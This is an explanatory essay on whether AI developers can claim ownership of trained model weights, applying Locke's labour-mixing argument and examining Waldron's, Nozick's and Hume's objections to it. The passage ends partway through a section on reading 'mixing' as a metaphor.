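# Does training a model on others' data make its weights the developer's property? Locke's labour argument and Waldron's objection

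## What are trained model weights, and what would it mean to own them?

The AI models behind chatbots and image generators consist mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer (the organisation that trains the model) obtains the weights by running a long computation over texts, images and other training data, most of which other people made. The developer then usually treats the weights as its own, keeping them secret or releasing them under a licence, and objecting when somebody else copies them.

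Whether it has any right to do so is partly a legal question and partly a moral one. On the moral question, the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke argued that a person comes to own an unowned thing by mixing labour with it. Training takes a great deal of labour, so the argument seems to apply to weights. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that labour is an activity, and that nobody can mix an activity into an object. If Waldron is right, the argument fails for ploughed fields as well as for weights. Even if someone can answer that objection, AI models raise a further difficulty, because the developer built them from other people's work, some of which already had owners.

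### How training produces weights

These models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that take in numbers and produce other numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that a neural network has a general structure, which programmers write as code, and weights, which nobody writes. In the function 2x + 5, the 2 and the 5 are like weights. Modern networks have billions of them.

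In outline, the developer of a language model collects text and cleans it, removing duplicates and error messages. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The weights start out random, so at first the network's output is gibberish. The software then feeds in a passage, and the network predicts each token from the tokens before it. The software measures how far the predictions were from the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. One of the Copyright Office's examples is a sentence from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". A training step on that sentence makes "people" a little more likely after "there are few". Another of its examples, from a children's novel by Lemony Snicket, begins "There are few sights sadder", and a step on that sentence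 adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely.

The process then repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further stage, post-training, adapts the result for particular uses, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human judges prefer. Each example changes a great many weights slightly, and later examples change them again, so a developer ordinarily cannot identify which weights came from Austen.

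Training produces a file of weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024) call weights "just numbers" in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, and they do nothing until other software carries out the calculations they specify. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, but the weights are expensive to replace, so developers guard them. Meta, for example, lets anyone read the code that defines the structure of its Llama 3.1 model, but asks people to open an account and accept a licence before they can download the weights.

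### Who contributes

Quite a few people have a hand in this, and they contribute very different things.

- Data contributors wrote, drew, recorded or programmed the examples. Their number can be enormous: for a language model that Google researchers described in 2022, the training data came to more than 2 billion documents, 4 million books among them.
- Engineers and researchers design the network, choose and filter the data, and run the training. Most of them work for the developer.
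- Annotators label examples and judge outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, though artificially generated data is reducing the amount of human work in it.
- Suppliers of computing power own the chips, unless the developer has its own. The supplier may even be a competitor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, although it competes directly with the Grok assistant from SpaceX's side.
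- Investors pay for all this. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that do it raise far more than that: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Contracts tie most of these people to the developer. Engineers get salaries, annotators get fees, chip owners get rent and investors get shares, and each of them can settle in advance who keeps the weights. Most data contributors, however, signed no contract. Henderson and Lemley observe that most developers take their data from the internet or other public sources, generally without permission. The developer and the data contributors therefore often have no agreement about who keeps the weights, and an argument from labour would have to settle the question instead.

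It would also have to do something that no contract can. Engineers can sign over to an employer only the rights they already have. If nobody's labour creates a right to stop strangers from copying the weights, agreements between engineers, investors and the developer won't create one either.

### What an owner of weights would have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) divides the standard title to a physical thing into a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to do what would otherwise be trespass, and a power to transfer the whole title. Use, exclusion and transfer are enough for most purposes, since licensing someone means lifting the exclusion for that person. An owner of weights could run the model or train it further, stop others from doing so, and sell the weights or leave them to creditors in a bankruptcy.

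Many philosophers and lawyers describe ownership as a bundle of rights, because a person can hold some of those rights without the others. The owner of a historic building may live in it or rent it out but may not knock it down. Similarly, a developer might be free to use its weights without having any right to stop others from using them. That would be a much weaker position, and probably not what anyone at an AI company means by "our weights".

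The right to exclude others is the part of ownership that most needs defending, because it imposes a duty on everyone else, including people who have never dealt with the owner. It also relies on public force. If workers occupy a steel factory to keep it open, the owner can have the police remove them and need not pay for the police. Anyone defending ownership of weights must therefore explain why strangers should leave the weights alone and why the public should help enforce that.

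Owning trained weights could mean owning a physical copy of them or having a right over the numbers themselves, wherever they are stored. The difference is like that between owning a printed novel and holding its copyright. If a thief takes the disk that holds the weights from a data centre, the developer has lost a physical object it owned, and nobody needs a theory about AI to explain what went wrong. If an employee instead copies the file onto a private disk, the developer still has its own disk and the same numbers. The employee may have broken a promise, and may have broken into a computer system. But if the copy then passes to a stranger who did neither, the developer can object to the stranger using it only if it has a right over the numbers. Developers usually want this broader right, because one leaked copy is enough to supply the whole world, and a right to the original disk would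 then be worth only about as much as the disk.

Terms of use are no substitute for ownership. The terms that AI companies attach to their models bind, at most, the people who accept them, whereas some rights in land, such as a right of way, bind whoever buys the land later. Henderson and Lemley point out that a user can post a model's outputs online, where a competitor who never agreed to the terms can train on them.

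That example shows that developers often want more than control of the pattern. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can transfer much of what a model can do without copying any weights, and the new model ends up with different numbers. Ruwitch (2026), in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, reports that the White House says Chinese firms use it to gain an edge. Anthropic has complained that rivals learned from Claude through millions of queries, and Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether that is theft or just learning. A right over the numbers would not cover distillation. The developer would need a right over what other people may learn from its model's behaviour, which is an awkward thing to claim for a company that learned from other people's books. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*,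 accuses Washington of inconsistency, since it calls training on the world's writing fair use (a use that needs no permission) but calls Chinese training on American outputs a "malicious attack". A developer could reply that its users accepted terms, while most authors on the open web imposed none. That may be true, but it would base the developer's claim on contracts rather than labour.

### Why using the weights does not use them up

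Weights and training data are both non-rival, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Ten companies can run the same weights at the same time, and people can still read a novel after a developer copies it into its training data. Chips and customers are rival. A chip that is busy with one person's question cannot answer another's at the same time, and a competitor with the same weights may well take a developer's customers. Copying the weights can therefore reduce a developer's income, but the developer still has the weights.

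Weights can be copied without taking them from anyone, which removes one familiar reason for having property. Two people cannot both eat the same apple, so a rule of ownership is useful for settling peacefully who gets it. Some philosophers, David Hume among them, have been read as holding that property makes sense only where things are scarce. Weights become scarce only when someone keeps them secret or has the right to exclude others, so the reason for excluding people must come from something other than scarcity. Labour is one candidate. Another is incentive, since fewer companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training if anyone could copy the result. That may be a good argument, but it does not depend on anyone having mixed their labour with anything, and it would support exclusion only for as long as exclusion kept companies investing.

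Data contributors face the same difficulty. Training a model on their books does not take the books away from them, so any complaint they have must be about use without permission, lost income, or a share in what the developer made.

### Two versions of the dispute

The answer depends on whether anyone owned the training data. *Pride and Prejudice* is close to unowned, because it was published in 1813, its copyright expired long ago, and anyone may copy it. A developer that trained only on such texts would be in roughly the position Locke had in mind, working on material open to all, and the question would be whether its work could turn any of that material into private property.

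Suppose instead that the data belonged to other people, who had not agreed to its use. The Lemony Snicket novel, for example, dates from 2000 and is still in copyright. Locke's argument is about unowned things, and a person who digs a neighbour's garden without asking does not ordinarily come to own it. On the face of it, then, the developer cannot use Locke's argument to claim the weights.

Training changes the weights, which began as random numbers that nobody owned, and leaves the novel unchanged. A developer could therefore reply that it laboured on something unowned, whoever owned the books. Data contributors could answer that random numbers are worthless and that everything valuable in the finished weights came from the data.

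Real training sets are often mixed, and some fit neither description. Researchers at Cornell trained an image generator called CommonCanvas on about 70 million pictures whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, which let others use a work on stated conditions. This permission resolves the contributors' complaint if the developer keeps to the conditions, but it does not explain why the developer may stop a stranger from copying the weights.

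### Who appeals to labour

People make Locke's labour argument about AI, but seldom on behalf of developers. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, quotes Locke's passage on mixing labour and applies it to users. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, observes that people increasingly tailor AI tools to their own values and goals, and may soon give AI agents access to their emails and files. He argues that the more labour users put into a tool, the more it takes on the attributes of property, and the harder it should be for the government to interfere with it. He was responding to the US Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge had put on hold.

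Ownership by either the user or the developer would give a government a reason to leave the tool alone. Which of them owns it matters a great deal in a dispute between the two, but Frazier, who calls his argument deliberately incomplete, does not say how to divide the tool. It is also doubtful how far the argument applies to the weights. Letting an agent read someone's email gives it new inputs but may leave its weights unchanged. The user's labour might then give them a claim to the settings and stored records, but not to the underlying model.

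Locke held that nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils. Frazier also suggests that this limit may count against film studios that use copyright to keep their archives out of training, and perhaps against firms that hoard scarce computing power. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If a user's labour in customising a chatbot should be rewarded, the labour of the people who made the films in a studio's archive should count too.

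Critics of the developers start with the people who produced the training data. *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, an essay on the Prindle Institute's ethics site, uses Locke to argue that programmers and data contributors have both mixed their labour into what a model produces, so each group has at least a partial claim to it. The essay is about outputs, but its reasoning also applies to weights, which are produced more directly from the data. The essay also considers the objection that a teacher whose essay shapes a student's thinking does not thereby own part of the student's later work. It replies that a model's output, unlike a student's, is wholly determined by its input. That is not quite true, because many systems pick each next token partly at random. The reply is also irrelevant, because Locke's argument depends on labour, and a mechanical process can have as much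 labour behind it as a creative one.

Ajunwa, writing in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, makes a related complaint about the workplace without relying on Locke. She uses the term "captured capital" for the coercive collection of data from workers to automate their work. Here too the contributors' labour came before the developer's, and in her cases they had little choice about giving it. By Locke's reasoning, coming first would give them a claim on the weights only if labour somehow stays in a thing through everything others later do with it.

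## How does Locke get from labour to ownership?

The mixing argument comes from chapter V of Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke was writing against theorists who held that subjects keep their property only as long as the king lets them. He wanted to show that people could own things before there were any kings, but this was difficult because he also held that God gave the earth "to Mankind in common" (section 25). An oak in a wood and its acorns then belong as much to one person as to another. Locke had to explain how anyone could acquire a right to keep the rest of mankind away from some of those acorns.

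The usual answer at the time was that people had agreed to divide things up. Robert Filmer, a royalist who believed that God gave the whole earth to Adam, had attacked that answer. Pomona College's teaching handout *Property background* (2015) includes the passages. Filmer argued that the agreement had to be unanimous, because each person had a right to use everything and the others could not take that right from someone who refused. Even if everyone once agreed, it is unclear why the agreement should bind their descendants. Anyone alive today could withdraw, reclaim the common right and take whatever he pleased.

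According to the philosopher Eric Mack, in Liberty Fund's *John Locke on Property*, Locke found these objections convincing. He rejected Filmer's story about Adam but accepted that general consent could not be the source of property. He therefore promised to explain private ownership "without any express Compact of all the Commoners", which means one person acting alone must be able to establish it.

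Whether that is possible depends partly on what "in common" means. If mankind owned the earth jointly, as a married couple might own a house, nobody could take a piece of it without asking the others. Mack thinks Locke meant only that no part of the earth originally belonged to anyone in particular. Section 35 supports this reading. Locke says there that common land in England is the joint property of a parish or of the country, and nobody may enclose it without the other commoners' consent, but that the earth was not like this at the beginning. But he also says that a person who wastes food has taken part of a neighbour's share, which doesn't fit well with the idea that nobody owned the earth. Perhaps the best reading is that everyone had a right to use the earth, but nobody had a right to any particular piece of it.

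### The argument of section 27

Locke gives the mixing argument in a single paragraph. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Every person owns his or her own person.
2. Every person therefore owns his or her own labour.
3. Someone who labours on a common thing joins that labour to the thing. (This is the premise that does the joining.)
4. Nobody may take a thing that contains another person's labour without that person's consent.
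5. So the thing belongs to the labourer, provided that enough and as good remains for others, and that the labourer takes no more than he or she can use before it spoils.

Premise 1 is self-ownership. Locke writes that "every Man has a Property in his own Person", and that nobody else has any right to it. Some modern philosophers use a stronger notion, such as G. A. Cohen's definition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which people own themselves when they have all the control over their bodies that a master would have over a slave. Locke can't have meant quite that. As Varden points out in *Locke on Property*, Locke regarded human beings as God's property, because God made them, and denied them any liberty to destroy themselves. His self-ownership is a right against other people, which is enough for the argument.

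Premise 2 seems to follow fairly easily. If nobody else has a right to control a woman's body, nobody else has a right to the work she does with it, unless she has agreed to work for them. Locke hardly distinguishes the right to one's body from the right to one's work, and in section 44 he calls each man the proprietor of his own person "and the actions or Labour of it".

Suppose she clears a patch of common ground and sows it with wheat. Premises 1 and 2 imply that her neighbours may not force her to clear it or chain her up to stop her, but they do not settle who may harvest the wheat. Locke uses premise 3 to get from her rights over herself to a right over the field. He says that she has "mixed" her labour with it, or "joyned" or "annexed" her labour to it. The field now has something of hers in it, so a neighbour who takes the field takes that as well. If nothing of hers is in the field,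 premise 4 does not apply, and her rights extend no further than her own body.

Mack defends premise 4 by comparing theft with forced labour. If a farmer spends a summer working on a field and a stranger then takes it, the stranger benefits from that work without the farmer's consent, much as if he had forced the farmer to work for him. Mack adds a condition that Locke leaves unstated, which is that the labourer must have deliberately changed the material for some future use. Only then has she invested her effort in it rather than wasted it.

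Locke must also show that people were free to take things from the commons in the first place, a premise that is not on the list. Owning your labour does not permit you to use it on whatever you like. A man owns his hands, but he may not pick his neighbour's apples with them.

### The argument from starvation

In section 28, Locke considers a man who has eaten acorns he had gathered under an oak. Everyone will agree that the nourishment is now his. Locke asks whether the acorns became his when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, brought them home or picked them up. Locke answers that picking them up must have made them his, because if it did not, nothing later could have.

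Locke argues that a person can take food from the commons without the consent of all mankind. If that consent were necessary, he writes, "Man had starved, notwithstanding the Plenty God had given him." The argument is a reduction to absurdity. Nobody could ever collect everyone's agreement, so nobody could ever rightfully eat. But God provided the food for people to live on, and people have a right to preserve themselves, so the consent requirement cannot hold. Section 29 makes the same point with a father who has put out meat for his children to share. If sharing required everyone's explicit consent, no child could cut a slice until all of them had agreed whose slice was whose.

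An opponent might accept the conclusion and say that people were obliged to starve. According to Mack, Locke replies in the *First Treatise* that God would hardly have made creatures who need food and surrounded them with it if he had wanted them to leave it alone. Mack also offers a version that relies less on God: everyone has a right to pursue a comfortable life, and they cannot do so without using natural things, so they cannot have a duty to leave those things untouched.

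This is a good argument for a permission to take food without asking. But Locke also concludes from it that whatever a person takes becomes private property, that labour makes it so, and that the same rule covers land. His examples go beyond survival too, since he lets a man gather a hundred bushels of acorns and barter what he cannot eat. And the argument works only against those who demand *express* consent, stated outright, because nobody would starve while waiting for a tacit agreement.

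### Eating without owning

Two earlier writers whom Locke's readers often compare with him had already explained how people could live off common things without owning them. In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of a book published in 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius says that God gave the earth to mankind in general, and each person took what he needed. Taking it away from him would have been unjust, but he did not own it. This common right of use, Grotius says, "supplied the place of private property". He borrows Cicero's example of a theatre, where the seats are common property but each spectator can call the one he occupies his own for the time being.

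Grotius thought that private property came later, when people wanted better food, clothes and houses, took up separate trades, and lived too far apart to bring everything to a common store. It required agreement, because nobody could read another man's mind to learn which things he meant to keep. The agreement might be an explicit division or a tacit understanding that whoever occupied a thing should have it.

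The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf told a similar story in *On Duty as regards the Acquisition of Ownership*, a chapter of a book from 1673. At first, things belonged "no more to one than to another". While people were few, they agreed that whatever a man had taken for his own needs should be his, but that its source should stay common, so a man owned the acorns he gathered but not the oak. When the population grew and people began to farm, they divided the land as well, to avoid quarrels. Pufendorf relied on agreement even more than Grotius did. Grotius thought it naturally wrong to take what another person had gathered, but Pufendorf thought it became wrong only once people had agreed that it was.

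Nobody starves on either account, because a hungry person can pick the acorns and eat them under the right that everybody has, without needing private property.

Johan Olsthoorn finds that Locke reaches a different conclusion from Grotius and Pufendorf because he makes two assumptions they did not share. One is an unusually broad idea of labour. Locke counts picking up an acorn, filling a pitcher at a fountain and chasing a hare as labour. By this definition, nobody can use a common thing without labouring on it, so if labour creates property, anyone who uses a common thing comes to own it. Grotius and Pufendorf reserved the word for things like farming and crafts. In their sense, a person who lived on acorns would not be labouring, so Locke's argument would give that person no property.

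Locke also treats every exclusive right of use as property. Mack cites a later section of the *Treatise* in which Locke denies that people own a thing if somebody else may take it without their consent. Locke reasons in the other direction too, concluding that the gatherer owns the acorns if others may not take them without his consent. But an exclusive right of use can fall short of ownership, as it does for Cicero's spectator. Nobody may push him out of his seat during the play, but he can't sell the seat, leave it to his children or come back next week and claim it. The distinction hardly matters for an acorn, which is soon eaten, but it matters much more for a field or anything else that lasts. By the time Locke moves from fruit to land in section 32, saying that people acquire property in both in the same way, he has already ruled out that a farmer might have a right to this year's crop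 but no permanent right to the ground.

Varden reads Locke's idea of labour more narrowly, as engaging with natural resources in a way that adds value. Picking an apple counts because the apple is then ready to eat, while throwing it on the ground does not. Olsthoorn replies to readings of this kind that putting water in a pitcher does not improve the water. That is true, but water is more useful in the kitchen than in the fountain, so the example doesn't settle much. Section 46 is better evidence for Olsthoorn, because Locke says there that acorns and apples belong to the gatherer "as soon as gathered", without asking whether anyone has improved them.

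Land is different in practice, because Locke thinks people gain title to it by farming it. A hunter who kills a deer owns the deer but not the forest. Locke concluded that much of America was still open to anyone who would plough it. Varden objects that nomadic peoples were also using that land productively, in ways Locke did not recognise.

### The two provisos

Even if labour does create property, Locke limits how much of it a person can acquire. At the end of section 27 he adds the sufficiency proviso, which says that the labourer's exclusive right holds at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". He uses it to answer the complaint that everyone else has lost something. In section 33 he compares the taker to a man who drinks from a river. However much the man drinks, the next person still has a whole river, so someone who leaves as much as others can use "does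 as good as take nothing at all". The words "at least" make it clear that the right holds while plenty remains, but less clear what happens when it runs out.

Readers disagree about how much is enough. Varden understands the proviso as a rule of fair shares, so if ten people land on an empty island, each may acquire a tenth of its berries, woods and beaches. Mack, in an essay for Liberty Fund, rejects the demand for equal shares. On his reading, the proviso requires that nobody find it harder to make a living by their own efforts than if the earth had stayed common. Varden also discusses what happens when an eleventh person swims ashore after five years. The first ten may have to give something up under a rule of equal shares, but not under Mack's rule if the settled island offers the newcomer at least as good a chance of making a living as the wild one would have.

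Locke claims in section 37 that a person who encloses land increases the common stock, because farmed land yields far more than wild land and the farmer can therefore live on much less of it.

Locke states the spoilage proviso in section 31 to answer the objection that his principles would let anyone take as much as he liked. A person may acquire only as much as he can use "to any advantage of life before it spoils". Anything more "is more than his share, and belongs to others". The rule applies to land too. If the grass in a field rots on the ground, somebody else may take the field even if it is fenced.

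This sounds like a strict limit, but Locke soon makes it easy to satisfy. A man with too many plums may give some away, or trade them for nuts that will keep for a year. He may also trade his goods for a piece of metal or a diamond and keep it all his life, because it never rots. What Locke forbids is letting things perish uselessly, and he says explicitly that the size of a man's holdings is not the problem. Once people agree to use money, they can sell whatever would have spoiled and hold as much land as they can pay for. (A file of weights does not rot either.)

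Locke says that a man who lets a basketful of acorns go mouldy has "robb'd others". It is not obvious why this wrongs anyone if the wood is full of acorns and his neighbours can still eat as much as they want. Mack traces the rule against waste to Locke's belief that God provided the natural world for use and not for waste. That explains the rule well enough, but a reader who leaves God out will need another reason to keep it. This may be partly why writers who speak of "the Lockean proviso" in the singular usually mean the requirement to leave enough for others.

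### Other arguments in the same chapter

Locke gives several reasons for thinking that labourers own what they work on, and he seldom separates them. Besides the argument that labourers mix their labour with the thing, later readers have found at least four others in his text.

One argument is that making something gives the maker ownership of it. Locke holds that God owns human beings because he made them, and some readers extend this principle, called maker's right, to human makers. A potter would then own a pot simply by having made it, whether or not any part of the potter is in the clay. Another argument is that labour adds value. Locke writes in section 40 that labour "puts the difference of value on every thing", and he estimates that it accounts for nine-tenths or more of the value of useful products. If nearly all the value of a loaf comes from the people who worked on it, they seem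 to have a better claim to it than anyone else.

Locke also appeals to desert. In section 34 he says that someone who wants a plot another person has improved, when land as good is available, wants "the benefit of another's Pains". The complaint is that the idle man has not earned what he wants. Locke appeals to God's command as well. God told people to subdue the earth, which Locke takes to mean improving it, and "by commanding to subdue, gave Authority so far to appropriate". Olsthoorn thinks that this command, rather than self-ownership or the need to survive, ultimately permits people to take things from the commons.

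In Locke's favourite example, the ploughed field, all of these reasons support the same person's claim, so Locke had little need to choose between them. In other cases, only some of them apply. A man who picks up acorns has laboured, but he has made nothing, and he hardly deserves much for so little effort.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Locke's talk of mixing labour is rhetoric that strengthens his other arguments rather than an argument in its own right. The hare example in section 30 lends this some support. Locke says that a hunter who is still chasing a hare has already "begun a Property" in it, and that others regard it as his. The hunter has worked, and may well deserve the hare, but he has not yet touched it.

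## Why does Waldron say that labour cannot be mixed with a thing?

Under Locke's argument, the woman who cleared and sowed common ground has a right to the field only if she has mixed her labour with it. Waldron (1983), in *Two Worries About Mixing One's Labour*, argued that she cannot have done so, because labour is not the kind of thing that can be mixed. He also argued that even if she could mix her labour with the field, that would not make her its owner. Both arguments reappear in his book *The Right to Private Property* (1988).

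Earlier critics had noticed that the phrase was odd. Geras, a political theorist who also rejects the mixing argument, writes in *De vruchten van de arbeid* ("The Fruits of Labour") that they mentioned the problem only in passing, some because they did not think it fatal and others because they thought it too obvious to discuss. Waldron's was the only extended discussion Geras knew of.

Waldron's two worries need separate answers. The first denies premise 3 of the mixing argument, that someone who labours on a common thing joins that labour to the thing. The second accepts premise 3 but denies that ownership follows. Proving that labour is a substance would answer the first worry, but it would not explain why putting labour into a field makes the field one's own. A rule that whoever supplies an ingredient owns the mixture would answer the second worry but not the first, because if labour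 cannot be mixed with a thing, the labourer has supplied no ingredient.

### The missing ingredient

Waldron compares labouring with cooking. Mixing needs at least two ingredients and an act that combines them. When a cook beats an egg into batter, the egg and the batter are the ingredients, and the beating is the act. The egg existed before the cook started and is still in the bowl, in a different state, when the cook stops.

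In the woman's case, the field corresponds to the batter, and her clearing, digging and sowing correspond to the beating, since they are what she does to the field. Nothing corresponds to the egg. Locke says that the other ingredient is her labour, but her labour is the clearing, digging and sowing, which we have already counted as the act. Counting them again as an ingredient is like saying that the cook mixes the beating into the batter. The beating makes a difference to the batter, but it isn't one of the ingredients.

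If the labour is the ingredient, it is hard to say what separate act mixes it in, because once she has cleared, dug and sown, there is nothing left for her to do. Any further act would presumably be labour too, and Locke would need yet another act to mix that in.

Philosophers call this sort of error a category mistake. It means treating something of one kind as if it were of another, as when somebody says that the number two is green. The term is hard to define exactly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* finds some of the obvious attempts too vague to be useful or simply incorrect. Waldron's objection does not depend on an exact definition, because it requires only that mixing takes two ingredients and that labouring on a thing involves just one, the thing itself.

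Many philosophers accept the objection. In Liberty Fund's *Response to Bas Van der Vossen* (2021), Brian Kogelmann says that critics accuse Locke of a "bizarre metaphysics", in which labour is a substance that people mix with objects as they would the ingredients of a cake. Another contributor to Liberty Fund (2021) reports that the idea of mixing has been "widely rejected as a conceptual confusion".

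The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on property adds that somebody's actions may explain an object's present shape, but they do not seem to last long enough to remain in it. If the woman finishes digging in October, only the furrows are left in March. Even if her digging could somehow be an ingredient of the field while she was doing it, she needs a right to the field mostly when she is not working on it, and by then the digging is over.

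Waldron is one of the entry's two credited authors, so it may not be independent support for his view. The other, James Penner, took responsibility for the entry with the January 2026 revision. The passage on mixing is not credited to either of them individually.

### What might be in the field instead

A defender of Locke could point to something else that a labourer leaves behind, such as sweat, which is a substance from her body and does mix with soil. But then a spectator could acquire land by sweating on it on a hot day, and an efficient worker who stayed cool would acquire very little.

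The seed is not labour, though it is a more promising candidate because it was hers, it is in the ground, and the wheat grows out of it. It would be in the ground even if it had fallen through a hole in her sack. Locke also thinks that a man owns the acorns he gathers, although gathering adds no seed to anything.

Labour can leave energy in a thing, and in that sense might be said to mix with it, but the amount of energy left seems to have nothing to do with who should own the thing. A stone lifted out of the soil and set on a wall keeps some of the energy spent lifting it, which it would release in falling. Most of the energy that goes into digging, however, escapes as heat, and a landslide can put far more energy into a field than any farmer does.

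She does leave behind a change. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this point more than two centuries before Waldron, in a footnote to *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume wrote that we join our labour to a thing only "in a figurative sense", and that properly speaking "we only make an alteration on it by our labour". The furrows are an alteration of the field because they are the shape its soil now has, not a second thing alongside the soil.

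The difference is easy to miss because "work" can mean either an activity or what the activity produces. "Her work" might be the digging or the dug field. Premise 2, that she owns her labour, is plausible if "labour" means the activity, while premise 3 is plausible if it means the result, since the furrows are in the field. But Locke needs "labour" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means the result, premise 2 becomes the claim that she owns what her digging produced, which is what he was supposed to prove.

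Even the claim that people own an activity is a little strange. Geras reports that the philosopher J. P. Day thought it made no logical sense. Geras disagrees. He admits that owning a stroke sounds odder than owning a leg, but he takes owning labour to mean having an exclusive right to control it, and people can have such a right over their actions as well as their limbs. This seems correct, and it saves premise 2, but it does not help with premise 3. The right to decide whether to dig is not something a woman could leave in the soil, and she still has it in full when she goes home.

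Some scholars have tried to defend the literal reading. Jaworski's *The Metaphysics of Locke's Labour View* (2011) answers the charge of incoherence, but admits that the answers require "strange metaphysical moves". Kotef's *Locke's Consuming Individual* (2022) argues that Locke took the word "mix" from Roman law, which had detailed rules about mixtures. Roman mixing always joined two objects, so on this reading "labour" has to stand for the labourer's body. Kotef presents this Roman origin as a hypothesis that research in Locke's letters and notes has yet to confirm.

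If labour means the body, the cooking comparison no longer leaves a gap. This reading also fits one of Locke's examples well. When a man eats venison, the meat becomes part of him, and nobody can take it back without injuring him. But Kotef accepts that this kind of mixing stops at consumption. A man does not become one body with a hare he is chasing, nor does a farmer with a ten-acre field. Kotef argues that to extend the theory to land, Locke has to replace the individual body with a whole household, including its servants and animals. This is an interesting reading of Locke, but it makes the mixture literal only by stretching "body" to include a fenced estate.

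### Why the labourer would gain the field

Even if labour were a substance and the field were now full of her labour, it would not follow that the field is hers. Locke moves straight from the first claim to the second. Premise 4, which forbids taking a thing that contains another person's labour, fills part of this gap, so the second worry is partly that we need a reason to believe that premise.

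The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own, rather than of gaining what I don't. He imagines spilling a can of his own tomato juice into the sea. The juice is radioactive, so he can check that its molecules have spread evenly through the water. Either he now owns the sea, or he has "foolishly dissipated" his tomato juice. Sachs quotes the passage on his website.

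Nobody thinks that a man who mixes his juice into the sea owns the sea, even though the juice was an ordinary substance, belonged to him and was thoroughly mixed in. This example doesn't depend on whether labour is an activity, so it would be just as much a problem for Locke if Waldron's first worry were mistaken.

One might reply that a can is tiny compared with the sea, and that perhaps the owner of an ingredient gains the mixture when the ingredient makes up enough of it. Geras reverses the example, so that somebody who owns a small sea pours a cup of it into a jug of tomato juice that belongs to nobody. It is less obvious here whether he must lose the water or might gain the juice. But anyone who relies on proportions needs a way to measure how much of a field is labour, and labour cannot be weighed. Locke could point to labour's large share of the value, but that is a different reason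 to favour the labourer, and it would apply whether or not any labour was in the soil.

In Waldron's own example, a man drops his ham sandwich into a vat of wet cement that belongs to nobody, and the cement sets before he can get the sandwich out. He then claims the concrete block because anyone who takes it will also take his sandwich. Waldron treats the claim as absurd, and it is, even though the sandwich is in the block, still in one piece, and the man never gave it away.

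I think most people would agree on reflection that the claim fails, because a right to a sandwich is meant to let its owner use it, whether he eats it, gives it to a friend or throws it to the ducks. He lost the chance to do any of these when the cement hardened, and having the block would not bring it back. So the stranger who takes the block deprives him of nothing he could still use. The woman's summer of digging is even harder to recover than the sandwich, because the sandwich might be drilled out of the cement, but she cannot get her summer back whoever harvests the wheat.

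The woman who dug has a better complaint than the man who dropped his sandwich into the cement, because she wanted the wheat and he was merely clumsy. Mack's condition that the labourer must have acted deliberately relies on that difference. But a man who dropped his sandwich in on purpose would not have a much better claim to the block of cement. And if the woman's purpose is what distinguishes her, the argument should include that purpose and could leave out the talk of ingredients.

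Geras describes a case where owning one part does seem to give somebody a claim to the whole. A man catches his leg in a trap left behind by a dead civilisation, and nobody can get him out. The trap belongs to nobody, and nobody else needs it, wants it or has done anything to deserve it. Geras says the man is surely entitled to the combination of leg and trap. That seems right, so the answer to Nozick's question sometimes favours the person who owned an ingredient.

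However, the case doesn't help Locke much. The man still owns and needs his leg, and nobody can take the trap without taking him too. The woman, by contrast, can leave her field with her body and her ability to work intact. Geras also notes that if other people had claims to the trap, the leg being stuck in it would not settle whose claim was better. In Locke's story, other people always have some claim, since everyone began with a right to use the common earth.

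Roman law, as Kotef describes it, does not treat supplying an ingredient as enough for ownership either. If somebody mixes corn belonging to two other people, the heap belongs to those two, in common or in their original shares, and not to the person who mixed it. If somebody makes mead from one person's honey and another's wine, the mead belongs to the maker, because he has made a new thing and is the first to hold it. A man who welds another's bronze arm to his own statue owns the arm permanently, but he does not if he only solders it on with lead. The lawyers asked whether a new thing had come into existence and whether its parts could be separated again.

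Hume made a related objection, that the mixing argument tacitly depends on accession, the rule by which the owner of a garden also owns its fruit and the owner of a cow owns its calf. For Hume, accession gives people things that are closely connected with what they already own and "inferior" to it. Locke would therefore have to treat the field as a minor attachment to the labour, as fruit is to a garden. But one could just as easily say that the labour is attached to the field, in which case whoever had the field would get the labour too.

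Even if the labourer does gain something, the idea of mixing leaves open how much. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars has mixed his labour with that plot, with the whole planet or with the whole uninhabited universe. A cook mixing batter does not have this problem, because the batter ends at the edge of the bowl. Locke's usual answer is that a person owns as much land as he tills and can use. That is sensible enough, but he bases it on facts about farming and need rather than on the idea of mixing.

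### If mixing is only a metaphor

The simplest reply to the first worry is that Locke never meant "mix" literally. People often say that a gardener puts years of work into her roses, without meaning that the work is physically in them. This reply is probably fair to Locke, since he thinks a hunter begins to own a hare before he touches it.

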